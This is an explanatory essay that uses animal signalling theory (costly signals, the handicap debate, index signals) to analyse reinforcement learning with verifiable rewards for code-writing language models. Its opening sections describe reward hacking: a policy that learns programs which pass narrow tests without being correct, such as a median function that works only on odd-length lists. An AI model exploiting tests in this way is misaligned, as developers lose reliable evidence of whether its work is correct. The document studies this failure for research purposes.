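# Index signals, costly signals and verifiable rewards as feedback that resists exploitation

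## Judging a hidden quality by a visible signal

Signalling theory is the part of evolutionary biology that studies communication between animals whose interests differ. Its central problem is reliability. An animal often has to judge a quality it cannot observe in another animal, such as health or fighting strength, by a trait or act it can observe. If making a good impression brings benefits, an animal of low quality could gain by giving the same display. Biologists have proposed two main reasons why such displays can still be informative: faking brings no net benefit (costly signals), or an animal without the quality cannot produce the display (index signals).

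A signal is a trait or act that evolved, or that someone produces, because it changes what a receiver does. A cue also informs a receiver but did not evolve to do so. When a jay calls at a stalking predator, the predator learns that the bird has noticed it and often gives up the hunt, so the call is a signal. If a predator hears a feeding bird rustle the leaves, the rustle is only a cue, and it puts the bird in danger.

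Mate choice is the standard example. A peahen cannot see how fit a peacock's chicks would be, but she can see his tail. As long as males with showy tails tend to father fit chicks, a preference for such tails serves her well. The preference also leads these males to father more chicks, so whatever produces a showy tail becomes more common in the next generation, whether or not it has anything to do with fitness.

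Developers who train a language model to write programs are in a similar position. They want programs that do what the task asks, but they cannot read every program the model produces during training, so they run tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the tests consist of five lists with known medians. A program that passes all five may well be correct. But if all five lists have odd length, a program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry will also pass, even though it is wrong for most lists of even length.

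This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its rewards from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human judgements. RLVR keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The verifier is the program that accepts or rejects a response, together with the software that runs it and reads its output. In mathematics, the verifier typically compares a final answer with a known solution. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes running the model's code against predefined test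 cases. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of language-model training in 2025.

### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) defines terms for a structure that peahens and training runs share. A regulator is any entity with an apparent goal, which is the state it seeks to bring about. The regulator pursues this goal by rewarding or selecting agents based on a proxy, an output or property of each agent that stands in for the goal.

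Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902. The French colonial government (the regulator) wanted fewer rats (the goal) and offered residents (the agents) one cent for every rat's tail (the proxy). Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats with no tails in the city, and some residents had begun breeding rats for the bounty.

| Role | Mate choice | Training on test results |
|---|---|---|
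| Regulator | The population of peahens | The training procedure that the developers set up |
| Goal | Fit offspring | Programs that do what the task asks |
| Agent | Peacocks | The possible responses among which the policy divides its probability |
| Proxy | The tail | The test result, 1 or 0 |

John and colleagues ascribe the goal of having fit offspring to a peahen because she behaves as if she were pursuing it, though she need not have it in mind. A training procedure can be said to have a goal in the same sense. The right-hand column doesn't list the model as the agent because John and colleagues list "potential strategies" as the agents in machine learning. This fits RLVR well, since responses compete for probability much as inherited variants of the tail compete for a place in the next generation, and neither kind of competition requires awareness.

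John and colleagues explain the use of proxies by three limits that every regulator faces. A regulator can act only on what it can observe, it cannot foresee every consequence of what it rewards, and to choose consistently between options it must rank them, which in practice means reducing each to a single number. A test suite has all three limits. It covers a finite set of inputs, someone wrote it before seeing the programs it would test, and it returns a 1 or a 0.

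John and colleagues' main claim is that whenever a regulator rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that pushes the proxy and the goal apart. For this to happen, the feedback must have consequences for the agents, so that the proxy gets optimised, and the system must be complex enough that some ways of producing the proxy are partly independent of the goal. Some causes then raise both the proxy and the goal, some raise only the goal, and some raise only the proxy. In the median task, an algorithm that handles every list raises both, clear code that another programmer can maintain raises only the goal, and returning the middle entry raises only the proxy. Selection by test results rewards the working algorithm and the middle-entry shortcut equally, and does not reward clarity. If a proxy-only route also takes less effort or is easier to find, which John and colleagues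 think is often the case, the population shifts towards it.

A signal can be exploited without any plan to cheat, although the residents of Hanoi had one and words such as "gaming" and "hacking" suggest one. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to the pouch. In one observation of the Virginia opossum, 18 newborns reached it and competed for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test in which speed stands in for quality. Marsupial infants are born with exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak infant that put its growth into its forearms will beat a healthier one that grew evenly. This requires no decision by the infant, only random variation and selection by the proxy. RLVR has both, because the policy samples its responses at random and the update favours those that pass.

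John and colleagues hypothesise that greater causal complexity makes it less likely that optimising the proxy also optimises the goal, but they say this still awaits a rigorous test. Optimisation pressure does not always make a proxy fail. A proxy may inflate and remain informative, as when every agent produces more of it and the regulator raises the bar. A direct causal link between proxy and goal, which biologists assume for index signals, can rule out divergence. Selection may also act on the regulator. Peahens that choose mates by uninformative tails leave fewer fit descendants, so selection corrects the preference over generations. A training run with a fixed verifier lacks this correction, so a bad test suite keeps rewarding the same mistakes until a person notices and rewrites it.

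Before anyone trains on test results, passing a test is closer to a cue than a signal, because the program has its features for other reasons and the result happens to inform the developer. Once training rewards passing, the policy produces programs with certain features because those features pass. The result has then become a signal, and its earlier accuracy in predicting correctness may no longer hold.

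### One step of training on verifiable rewards

Suppose the policy receives the median task and samples eight programs. The verifier runs the tests on each and accepts two, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25. The training algorithm subtracts this mean from each reward to get the program's advantage, which is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for each accepted program and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for each rejected one. The advantages sum to zero (2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0). For each program, the algorithm also computes the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that program more likely. It multiplies each direction by the program's advantage, averages the eight results and moves the parameters a little that way. The resulting pressure pushes the policy towards the two accepted programs and away from the six others.

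Bay and Yearick (2026) analyse this step and its variants in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean from each reward. The more common original, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. With k accepted programs out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Here it is √12/8, or about 0.43, and the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends caution about this division because the deviation can be small on very easy and very hard prompts, and dividing by it can then make the updates unstable. The division changes how strongly each task counts, but not which programs the update favours.

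Bay and Yearick also show that the update vanishes when all the responses in a group receive the same reward, as when the tests reject all eight programs. If a policy's programs pass a quarter of the time, all eight fail in about one group in ten (0.75 to the eighth power). So on a hard task, much depends on which response happens to pass first. If exactly one of the eight passes, it receives +0.875 and the other seven receive −0.125 each, even if the one that passed is the program that returns the middle entry and one of the others came close to a correct solution.

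This calculation uses the verifier's rewards without checking whether the programs are correct. As Bay and Yearick write, "GRPO does not decide truth by itself". Suppose that one of the two accepted programs computes the median of any list, while the other works only for lists of odd length. The second is an accepted error, a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. Both programs receive +0.75. If the verifier rejected a correct program, perhaps because it printed the result in an unexpected format, that would be a false rejection, and the program would receive −0.25 along with the failures.

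The objective of the whole training run also does not distinguish correct responses from errors the verifier accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write R(x, y) for the verifier's reward for response y to prompt x, and c(x, y) for the response's correctness, each either 0 or 1. An accepted error is a case with R = 1 and c = 0. Training maximises the average of R, which is the probability that a sampled response is accepted and does not depend on c. If the verifier makes no false rejections, as Moya and colleagues assume, this probability is the probability of a correct response plus that of an accepted error. A policy with 20% correct responses and 5% accepted errors therefore has the same value, 0.25, as one with 5% correct responses and 20% accepted errors.

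### When reward rises and correctness falls

Two policies with equal reward but unequal correctness are a warning sign. The failure itself occurs when reward rises during training while correctness falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives what it presents as the first formal definition. It compares a true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy reward, which training optimises. A policy's return under either one is its expected total reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If the first policy above moved from 20% correct and 5% accepted errors to 15% correct and 20% accepted errors, the verifier's reward would climb from 0.25 to 0.35 while correctness dropped by a quarter, and a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

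Skalse and colleagues also define hackability as a property of the reward functions themselves, independent of any particular run. Two reward functions with returns J₁ and J₂ are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), meaning that switching from π to π′ improves the first return and worsens the second. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. In this example, leaving rooms out of the proxy is harmless as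 long as the omitted rooms together are not worth more than any single room it counts, a condition that few test suites could be shown to meet for the inputs they omit.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that choose with probabilities, as language models do), a proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair only in trivial cases, where one reward is constant or the two rank every policy alike. Non-trivial unhackable pairs exist only for restricted sets of policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) contains the objection that a condition is too restrictive to be useful if a proxy can meet it only by being equivalent to the true reward. A better definition, on this view, would separate reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the true reward, and would name a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The objection is fair,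 and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative. If a pair is hackable, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but whether training makes that change depends on the policy, the verifier and the optimisation.

People who build these systems have made stronger claims for programmatic checks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks after finding them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker", though it also warns that some solutions pass verification but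 fail to generalise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as another imperfect proxy because its checks are objective but narrow. A check on the final answer, for example, gives the same score to sound reasoning and a lucky guess.

In terms of signalling theory, the disagreement is over whether a program's acceptance of a response is a signal of correctness that cannot be faked, one that is not worth faking, or neither.

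## Costly signals, which do not pay to fake

A signal that any sender could fake may still be honest if faking it costs more than it gains. In biology, this idea goes back to Amotz Zahavi. His *Mate Selection* (1975) proposed that females prefer males whose ornaments seem to endanger them because such ornaments test the males' quality. A peacock that drags a huge tail and still lives long enough to breed has survived something that would have killed a weaker male, so a peahen that chooses him can be confident of his quality. Zahavi called the ornament a handicap, and his claim that signals are reliable because they are costly became known as the handicap principle.

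According to *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó's (2019) critical history of the idea, Darwin thought selection could favour a harmful ornament as long as the male gained more in matings than he lost in survival. Zahavi thought the harm itself made the ornament useful. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith replied that a choosy female's offspring inherit the handicap along with the quality, and that the quality need not outweigh the handicap. Richard Dawkins added that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. Three theoretical models tested Zahavi's argument, including one in which only sons carried the ornament, and none supported it.

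Zahavi then went further and argued that waste itself makes a signal reliable, because only a sender with plenty to spare can waste some of it. Signals should therefore use more resources than they need to convey the message. Natural selection favours efficiency, so he proposed a separate process, "signal selection", that favours waste. He extended the principle to all communication, even between the cells of one body. Penn and Számadó object that he never explained how signal selection works. They also deny that the signals are wasteful, because selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. A signal that shortens a male's life is not wasteful if it helps him father more chicks.

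Zahavi made a more modest proposal in a 1977 letter. He suggested that males adjust their displays to their condition, because the same display costs a weak male more than a strong one. He later described a reliable signal as one "more costly to a cheater than to an honest individual". This version requires neither waste nor a special kind of selection, and it is the one later models support.

### Spence's job market and a two-type example

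The economist Michael Spence had published much the same logic in 1973, in a model of hiring. As Penn and Számadó describe it, an employer cannot observe an applicant's ability but can observe their level of education. Employers pay more to people they believe are able. Education takes money, time and effort, and in the model this cost is higher for less able people. Able applicants therefore get more education, and employers can infer ability from it even if studying has not made anyone better at the job. Spence stressed that the inference fails unless the cost of the signal falls as ability rises.

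A signal can be honest even if it costs honest senders nothing, as long as faking it costs more than being believed is worth. Suppose senders are either good or bad, and receivers treat anyone who sends the signal as good. Being believed is worth 10 to a sender of either type, and staying silent earns 0. If the signal costs good senders 0 and bad senders 12, a good sender gains 10 by sending it and a bad sender would lose 2. Only good senders send it, so receivers are right to believe it and no one incurs the cost of 12.

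If the signal costs both types 9, each gains 1 by sending it, so everyone sends it and receivers learn nothing about who is good. This arrangement will not last, because receivers who learn nothing have no reason to respond, and senders then have no reason to send the signal. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, describes the general danger that when everybody lies, nobody listens, and lying is then not worth the trouble.

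Write b for the benefit of being believed, and c_G and c_B for the cost to good and bad senders. A good sender sends the signal if b − c_G > 0, and a bad sender stays silent if b − c_B < 0. Both conditions hold when

c_G < b < c_B.

The benefit must exceed the good sender's cost and fall short of the bad sender's. With b = 10, different costs lead to these outcomes:

| Cost to good senders | Cost to bad senders | Who sends | What receivers learn |
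|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Good senders | Who is good |
| 6 | 12 | Good senders | Who is good |
| −2 | 12 | Good senders | Who is good |
| 0 | 9 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 9 | 9 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 11 | 11 | Nobody | Nothing |

If bad senders face a cost of 12, the signal stays honest whether good senders face a cost of 6, 0 or −2 (meaning they profit from the act itself). A difference in cost is not enough by itself to keep the signal honest. If good senders face a cost of 0 and bad senders a cost of 9, faking still earns a profit of 1. If both types face the same cost, the signal cannot distinguish them, because both will send it when the cost is below 10 and neither will when it is above 10.

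A signal can be reliable even if it costs every sender the same, as long as good senders benefit more from being believed. If being believed is worth 12 to good senders and 5 to bad ones, and the signal costs 9, good senders gain 3 by sending it and bad senders would lose 4. Some models of begging chicks work this way, since a mouthful of food is worth more to a hungry chick than to a full one.

Zahavi's original test also fits the condition, although every male in it carries the same tail. Fraser points out that the tail uses up a larger share of the resources a weak male has for feeding, mating and everything else. The costs in the condition are therefore losses of fitness, which may differ greatly between two males with identical tails.

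### Grafen's model and the case against waste

Most animal signals vary in intensity. In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen published a model in which each male chooses how much to advertise and females judge his quality by that amount. The model assumes that males can adjust their advertising to their own quality, and that the marginal cost, the cost of advertising a little more, is higher for lower-quality males.

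Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, use Grafen's example, in which a male's fitness is his reproductive success multiplied by his chance of survival. The chance of survival is q^a, where q is his quality, between 0 and 1, and a is how much he advertises, so each extra unit of advertising multiplies his survival by q. If one more unit would raise any male's reproductive success by 60%, it would multiply the fitness of a male of quality 0.7 by 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, a gain of 12%, and that of a male of quality 0.5 by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80, a loss of 20%. Because only the better male benefits from advertising more, females are right to take heavier advertising as a sign of quality.

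Grafen said that his model vindicated Zahavi. He wrote that stable signalling between parties with conflicting interests "necessitates honesty, which necessitates waste". The field largely accepted this. Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi publicly at a Royal Society meeting, and Dawkins revised his scepticism in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

Penn and Számadó find Grafen's model logically sound but deny that it supports the handicap principle. In their view, it formalises Zahavi's letter of 1977 and is nearly identical to Spence's model. They dispute Grafen's statement that all males spend more on advertising than they need to. Each male in the model spends the amount that maximises his fitness, and if he spent less he would lose more in matings than he gained in survival. Grafen also wrote that selection favours the signal because it reduces the male's fitness, but he immediately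 added that it reduces one component of fitness and that the females' response more than makes up for the loss. With that qualification, the statement agrees with Darwin.

A further objection is that the equations constrain only the marginal cost at equilibrium, a state in which no male or female could do better by behaving differently. To conclude that honest males also bear a positive total cost, Grafen had to assume separately that the worst males bear none. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage, 2022) similarly calls the model "perfectly Darwinian" and describes the wastefulness as Zahavian rhetoric.

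Even for mate choice, the model does not settle whether a female gains overall if her mate's advertising also harms her or her young, which was Maynard Smith's original worry. Penn and Számadó know of only one study of this question, by Nöldeke and Samuelson, who found an honest equilibrium only when females do not bear the cost of the males' advertising.

### Honest signals that cost nothing, or less

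Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, showed that, in general, an honest signal can have any cost at equilibrium, including zero or a negative cost.

In this model, the receiver holds a resource and the signaller asks for some of it, as a chick begs its parent for food. Let z be the amount the chick asks for, B(z) the benefit of getting it, and ẑ the amount that is best for the parent to give a chick in that condition. If begging had no other consequences, the chick would usually ask for more than ẑ. The trade-off function T(z) covers all the request's other effects on the chick's fitness, so its fitness is w = B + T. The signal is honest and stable if w peaks at ẑ, because the chick then does best by asking for the amount that is best for the parent to give.

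Számadó and his co-authors asked which functions T put the peak there. Near ẑ, all of them have the form

T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B. D is the effect of the signal on an honest chick: a negative D is a cost, a positive D a benefit. The next term cancels the slope of B at ẑ, so that a slightly larger request brings no first-order gain. The squared term, with ε greater than zero, ensures that ẑ is a peak and not a trough. Adding the expansion of B around the same point gives

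w(z) = B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)² + …

Changing D raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. The loss from a small lie depends on ε, which can stay the same even when D changes.

For example, suppose B(z) = 8z − z², so the chick benefits most from 4 units of food, and the parent does best by giving 3. With ε = 1, the formula gives T(z) = D − 2(z − 3). A chick that asks for 3 units has a fitness of 15 + D. One that asks for 4 gets a benefit of 16 but loses 2 through T, which leaves 14 + D. Exaggerating lowers the chick's fitness by 1 whether honest begging harms it (D = −5), has no effect on it (D = 0) or benefits it (D = 5).

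The separation is complete only when benefits and trade-offs are added together. Grafen's model multiplies them, so D also appears in the other terms of T. The abstract of the 2023 paper claims that equilibrium cost and stability are independent in both kinds of model, but the results establish this only for the additive kind. Számadó and colleagues do show that both kinds have honest equilibria at which the signal is free or beneficial.

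Earlier models missed the equilibria in which honest signals are free because of two common assumptions: that a stronger signal always costs more, and that the lowest-quality senders send nothing and bear no cost. Together, these assumptions imply that every other sender bears some cost. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may be realistic in some cases. Their method starts from the honest outcome and constructs a function that produces it, which proves that free honest signals are possible. It does not show that they are common or how a population would reach such an equilibrium, and it does not rule out dishonest equilibria.

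Field evidence is consistent with the idea that honest signals can place little burden on the signaller, though it does not settle the matter. Begging uses less of a chick's energy than biologists had often assumed, and peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. But stronger males may grow longer trains, so the peacock finding does not show how much a long train would hinder a weak male, and the signal's honesty depends on that.

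### Costly signalling without waste

Defenders of costly signalling theory can accept all of this, because they do not base the theory on waste. Fraser emphasises differential cost, meaning that a signal must cost a dishonest sender more than an honest one, and enough to make lying unprofitable. He uses a model by Lachmann and colleagues in which a sender can claim any quality up to its true level for free, but any exaggeration is fatal. Honest senders incur no cost, but the cost they would incur by lying explains their honesty. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen himself now take the same position in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, where honest signals can have a low cost as long as faking is potentially costly enough.

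Fraser wrote partly in response to two surveys that did not count a signal as costly if punishment of liars keeps it honest. He divides costs into intrinsic ones, such as the energy needed to grow a tail, and ones that other animals impose. Fulmars competing for food press breast to breast, which exposes each bird to injury if its rival attacks. A nearly full chick gains little from more food, and loud begging may bring a predator to the nest.

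Lachmann and colleagues predicted that signals would rely on imposed costs where receivers can check a claim quickly and easily, and on intrinsic costs where receivers learn the truth too late, as with a mate's genes. Fraser offers two possible counterexamples. Gazelles that spot a stalking predator make high leaps, which seem to use energy, an intrinsic cost, although the predator could test their speed by giving chase. Chicks' begging seems to depend on an imposed cost, the risk from predators, although a parent cannot readily check how hungry a chick is. He concedes that the facts of both cases are disputed.

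Számadó, Zachar and Penn agree that signals are honest because cheating is costly, but they reject the label "costly signalling" and call their own account signalling trade-off theory. They define a trade-off as a relation between two quantities in which one cannot increase without the other decreasing. They prefer the term because a cost alone deters nobody. A cheat also considers what it would gain by cheating, and "trade-off" covers both. They argue that when interests conflict, signals are honest if and only if senders of different quality face suitably different trade-offs. Their earlier preprint, *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (2023), gives the example of butterflies. If edible and toxic species face the same trade-off in producing a wing pattern, both can produce it and the edible ones deceive, as in the row of the table where the signal costs everyone 9.

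The two sides now largely agree on what keeps a signal honest, and much of their remaining disagreement is about terminology. The term "trade-off" covers cases in which only the benefits differ, and it discourages biologists from measuring the costs honest animals incur as if that were a test of honesty. But the term excludes little. At any intermediate optimum, a little more of a trait brings as much loss as gain, so a model in which honesty is the best choice will nearly always contain some kind of trade-off. Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman (2015) go further in *The Handicap Principle Is an Artifact*, treating cost as only one of several factors that prevent deception, and probably not the most important.

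An experiment can separate the trade-off account from the handicap principle. Számadó and colleagues lay out nine combinations: the signal is beneficial, free or costly, and senders face no trade-off, the same trade-off or one that depends on their quality. The handicap principle predicts honesty wherever the signal is costly, and the trade-off theory predicts it wherever the trade-off depends on quality, so they disagree in four of the nine. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports a signalling game of this kind with human players. According to the 2023 preprint, people were honest in every treatment where the trade-off depended on quality, whether the signal was costly, free or beneficial. This is evidence that honest signals don't need to be wasteful, but it doesn't count against Fraser, whose version of costly signalling also allows them to be free.

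Charging every sender the same fee makes a signal honest only if faking it already costs more than sending it honestly. In the earlier example, the signal costs good senders 0 and bad senders 9, and being believed is worth 10. If the receiver charges everyone a fee of 2, the costs rise to 2 and 11, and bad senders drop out. Any fee between 1 and 10 does the same, while a larger one drives out good senders too. But if the signal costs both types 9 before the fee, a fee below 1 keeps everyone in and a fee above 1 drives everyone out. The same need for a difference in cost would hold for training on a verifier's rewards, whatever serves as the cost there.

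## Index signals, which the wrong sender cannot produce

A tiger that claims a territory rears up against a tree and scratches the trunk as high as it can reach. Any tiger that finds the marks can tell that a big animal made them. A small tiger might gain by leaving marks at the same height, but it cannot reach that high, so it needs no penalty to keep it honest.

In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper define an index as a signal whose intensity depends causally on the quality it signals, so that no sender can fake it. One of their examples is a cat that arches its back. Arching makes the cat look larger, but its skeleton, muscles and fur limit how large it can look. A small cat can therefore exaggerate its size and still look smaller than a large cat that does the same.

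The cost of an index to a bad sender, c_B, is effectively infinite. If receivers increased the reward tenfold, bad senders might start to fake a costly signal, but they still could not fake an index.

### Cues, conventional signals and amplifiers

A cat's body size is only a cue to its rivals, whereas its arched back is a signal. The biologist Oren Hasson made this difference measurable in *Towards a General Theory of Biological Signaling* (1997) by splitting an animal's fitness into a social part, which depends on how others respond to a trait, and a basal part, which covers everything else. A cue stays close to the value best for the basal part alone, while a signal moves away from it because the response of others makes up for the loss.

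Costly signals and indices can both track quality closely, so an observer who sees no cheats in a population cannot tell which it uses. Magnus Enquist separated the two in a 1985 model of animal contests. According to Penn and Számadó, he distinguished signals that vary because senders choose differently from signals that vary because senders perform differently, and he cited the calls of toads and stags as examples of performance. Számadó and colleagues object that the physical constraints behind the supposed examples remain untested. They add that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine whether an animal is unable to fake a signal or would lose more than it gained by faking it.

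Conventional signals have no such link to quality. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, give the example of badges of status, plumage patterns that mark a bird as dominant but may not match its fighting ability. In several species, dominant birds attack wearers of high-status badges more often than other birds, which can leave a bird with a false badge worse off. The honesty of a badge therefore depends on how other birds behave, unlike the height of a scratch mark, which depends only on the tiger that made it.

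The boundary between an index and an amplifier caused more trouble. An amplifier makes a difference in quality easier to see. Hasson's examples include a bird fanning its tail, which exposes the condition of the feathers, and a dark line along a feather's edge, which shows wear. In a July 2000 letter to Maynard Smith, who was then preparing the book with Harper, Hasson (2000, *Debating about Animal Signals & Communication*) separates the two by their effect on senders of poor quality. Every cat gains by arching its back, because a cat that stays flat looks smaller than it could, so Hasson calls the arched back an index. Fanning a tail helps only a bird with good feathers and harms one with poor feathers, so he calls it an amplifier.

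Amplifiers and indices in Hasson's sense therefore have different histories. An amplifier is reliable from the first animal that uses it, because it only reveals existing differences. An index begins as an exaggeration. Suppose one cat stands 25 centimetres high and another 30, and arching adds a fifth to a cat's height. If only the small cat arches, both appear 30 centimetres high and a rival cannot tell them apart. Once both arch, they appear 30 and 36 centimetres high, and the rival can again tell which is larger. The trait spreads because it benefits every cat that has it, and it becomes reliable only after it has spread.

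Amplifiers also differ from indices in having an opposite, which Hasson calls an attenuator. An attenuator hides differences between senders, as a feather pattern that concealed wear would. It benefits poor senders at the expense of good ones, while an amplifier does the reverse. The evolution of an amplifier is harder to explain than that of an index, because some of its bearers lose by it. If the amplifier is a behaviour, such as fanning the tail, it can become conditional, so that only birds with good feathers do it. Hasson had published separate models for fixed patterns, which cannot be switched off when the bearer's condition declines.

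Maynard Smith (2000) replied that they agreed about evolution and differed only about words. He and Harper had introduced "index" in 1995 in almost the sense that Hasson already gave to "amplifier". They stressed that nobody can fake such a signal mainly to distinguish it from a handicap. He accepted that back-arching is unreliable when it first appears. According to Hasson's web page *Animal Signals*, which shares its title with the book, Harper conceded in 2006 that he and Maynard Smith had used "index" broadly enough to include amplifiers and attenuators.

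Under the broader definition, a sender without the quality still cannot match one that has it, which is the property that matters most for honesty. Hasson's narrower definition adds a condition that the broader one leaves unstated. For example, whether a rival can trust a cat's arched back depends on how many other cats are arching theirs.

### Why selection keeps the link between signal and quality

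Saying that a signal cannot be faked explains why a particular animal does not cheat today, but not why no mutation has given its descendants a way to cheat. Biologists distinguish proximate explanations, which describe the mechanism in the body, from ultimate explanations, which describe why selection has kept that mechanism.

Biologists have found mechanisms in growing animals that look like indices. A male rhinoceros beetle's horn is a weapon whose size varies greatly with the male's condition. *Mechanisms of Honest Signaling in Condition Dependent Growth in Exaggerated Traits*, a study of these beetles, presents evidence that such traits arise when a structure becomes extra-sensitive to insulin and related growth factors, which link growth to condition. A male in poor condition would then grow a small horn even if a large one would serve him better.

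Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014) argue in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* that findings of this kind are compatible with costly signalling theory. Some biologists had taken them as evidence for the index hypothesis and against costly signalling. Biernaskie and colleagues built a mechanism of signal growth into a costly signalling model and found that selection can favour an index because dishonesty is costly. They conclude that costly signalling theory gives the ultimate explanation for honesty, while the index hypothesis describes one proximate mechanism, possibly a very general one, by which animals achieve it.

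Natural selection can preserve an index signal by removing mutants that fake it. Suppose that a beetle's nutrition determines the length of its horn, and that a mutation breaks this link, so that a poorly fed male grows a long horn. Suppose also that being taken for a strong male raises his fitness by 10, but the long horn lowers it by 12 because it uses up resources he needs to survive. His fitness falls by 2 overall, so the mutation dies out and the link persists. The beetles in this population cannot fake the signal because faking it would have lowered their ancestors' fitness. If food became plentiful and the long horn lowered fitness by only 9, the mutant would gain 1, so the mutation would spread and the link would decay.

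So the same signal can be impossible to fake within one lifetime and merely too costly to fake over many generations. This argument fits a beetle's horn better than a tiger's scratch mark. A mutation might make horn growth independent of nutrition, but a mutation that let a tiger reach higher would also make it bigger, at least in reach. How far selection can loosen an index depends on whether the signal reflects the animal's quality because of a growth rule that could have been different or because of geometry.

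Számadó and colleagues accept the distinction between the two kinds of explanation and use it against the index hypothesis. They argue that if a constraint stops animals from cheating, someone still has to explain how the constraint evolved and what maintains it. Both sides agree that the constraint alone is not a complete explanation. Számadó and colleagues add the trade-offs that senders face, and Biernaskie and colleagues add the cost of dishonesty.

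### From free cues to costly handicaps

The same three biologists later asked how far a signal will depart from the cue it evolved from. Their 2018 model, *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, starts with a trait that already varies with quality for reasons unrelated to signalling. For example, a stronger bird may fly best with a longer tail. Females come to prefer longer tails, and males then gain by growing tails longer than is best for flight.

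Let q be a male's quality, a the size of his trait and p the quality that females infer from it. The size that would be best for him if nobody were watching is

n(q) = a_min + β(q − q_min),

where q_min is the lowest quality in the population and a_min the best trait size for a male of that quality. The slope β is the amount by which the best size rises with each unit of quality. The male's fitness is

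w = exp(λp) · exp(−½((a − n(q))/σ)²).

The first factor is the benefit of being judged a good mate, and λ sets how much that judgement matters. The second is the harm from a trait that is larger or smaller than n(q), with a small σ meaning that even a slight departure does great harm. To prevent the choice of units, such as millimetres or centimetres of tail, from affecting how steep the slope appears, the 2018 paper suggests setting λ = σ = 1. The logarithm of fitness is then

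ln w = p − ½(a − n(q))².

Consider a male who grows his trait a little more. Females raise their estimate of him at a rate P′(a), the slope of the rule by which they infer quality from the trait. The harm grows at a rate a − n(q), the amount by which he already exceeds his best size. He does best where the two rates are equal:

a − n(q) = P′(a).

The left-hand side is the male's exaggeration. In this model, a male of the lowest quality does not exaggerate. As quality rises, exaggeration increases at first and then levels off. From there on, each unit of quality adds β units to the trait, so a female infers 1/β more units of quality from each extra unit of the trait. P′(a) and the exaggeration therefore both approach 1/β.

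The same equations show how much fitness a male loses by signalling honestly and by faking. At the limit, an honest male's trait exceeds its best size by 1/β, which multiplies his fitness by exp(−1/(2β²)). If he instead copies a male one unit better than himself, females raise their estimate of him by 1, but his trait exceeds its best size by β + 1/β. Overall, his fitness is exp(−β²/2) times what it would have been had he signalled honestly.

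| Slope β | Limit of exaggeration, 1/β | Fitness that exaggeration costs an honest male | Fitness that a male loses by copying one a unit better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 86% |

The percentages in the third column compare the male with one whom females judge equally good but whose trait is the best size for its other functions. They don't mean that he would do better if he stopped exaggerating, because females would then judge him to be worse than he is.

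When the slope is steep, males of different quality already have very different traits, and a poor male who copied a good one would do himself serious harm. Good males therefore have little need to exaggerate, and the signal remains close to a cue that imposes no extra burden. When the slope is shallow, copying does a poor male little harm, so good males must grow their traits far beyond the useful size to stay ahead, and the signal becomes a severe handicap. As β falls towards zero, the exaggeration grows without limit for every male above the lowest quality.

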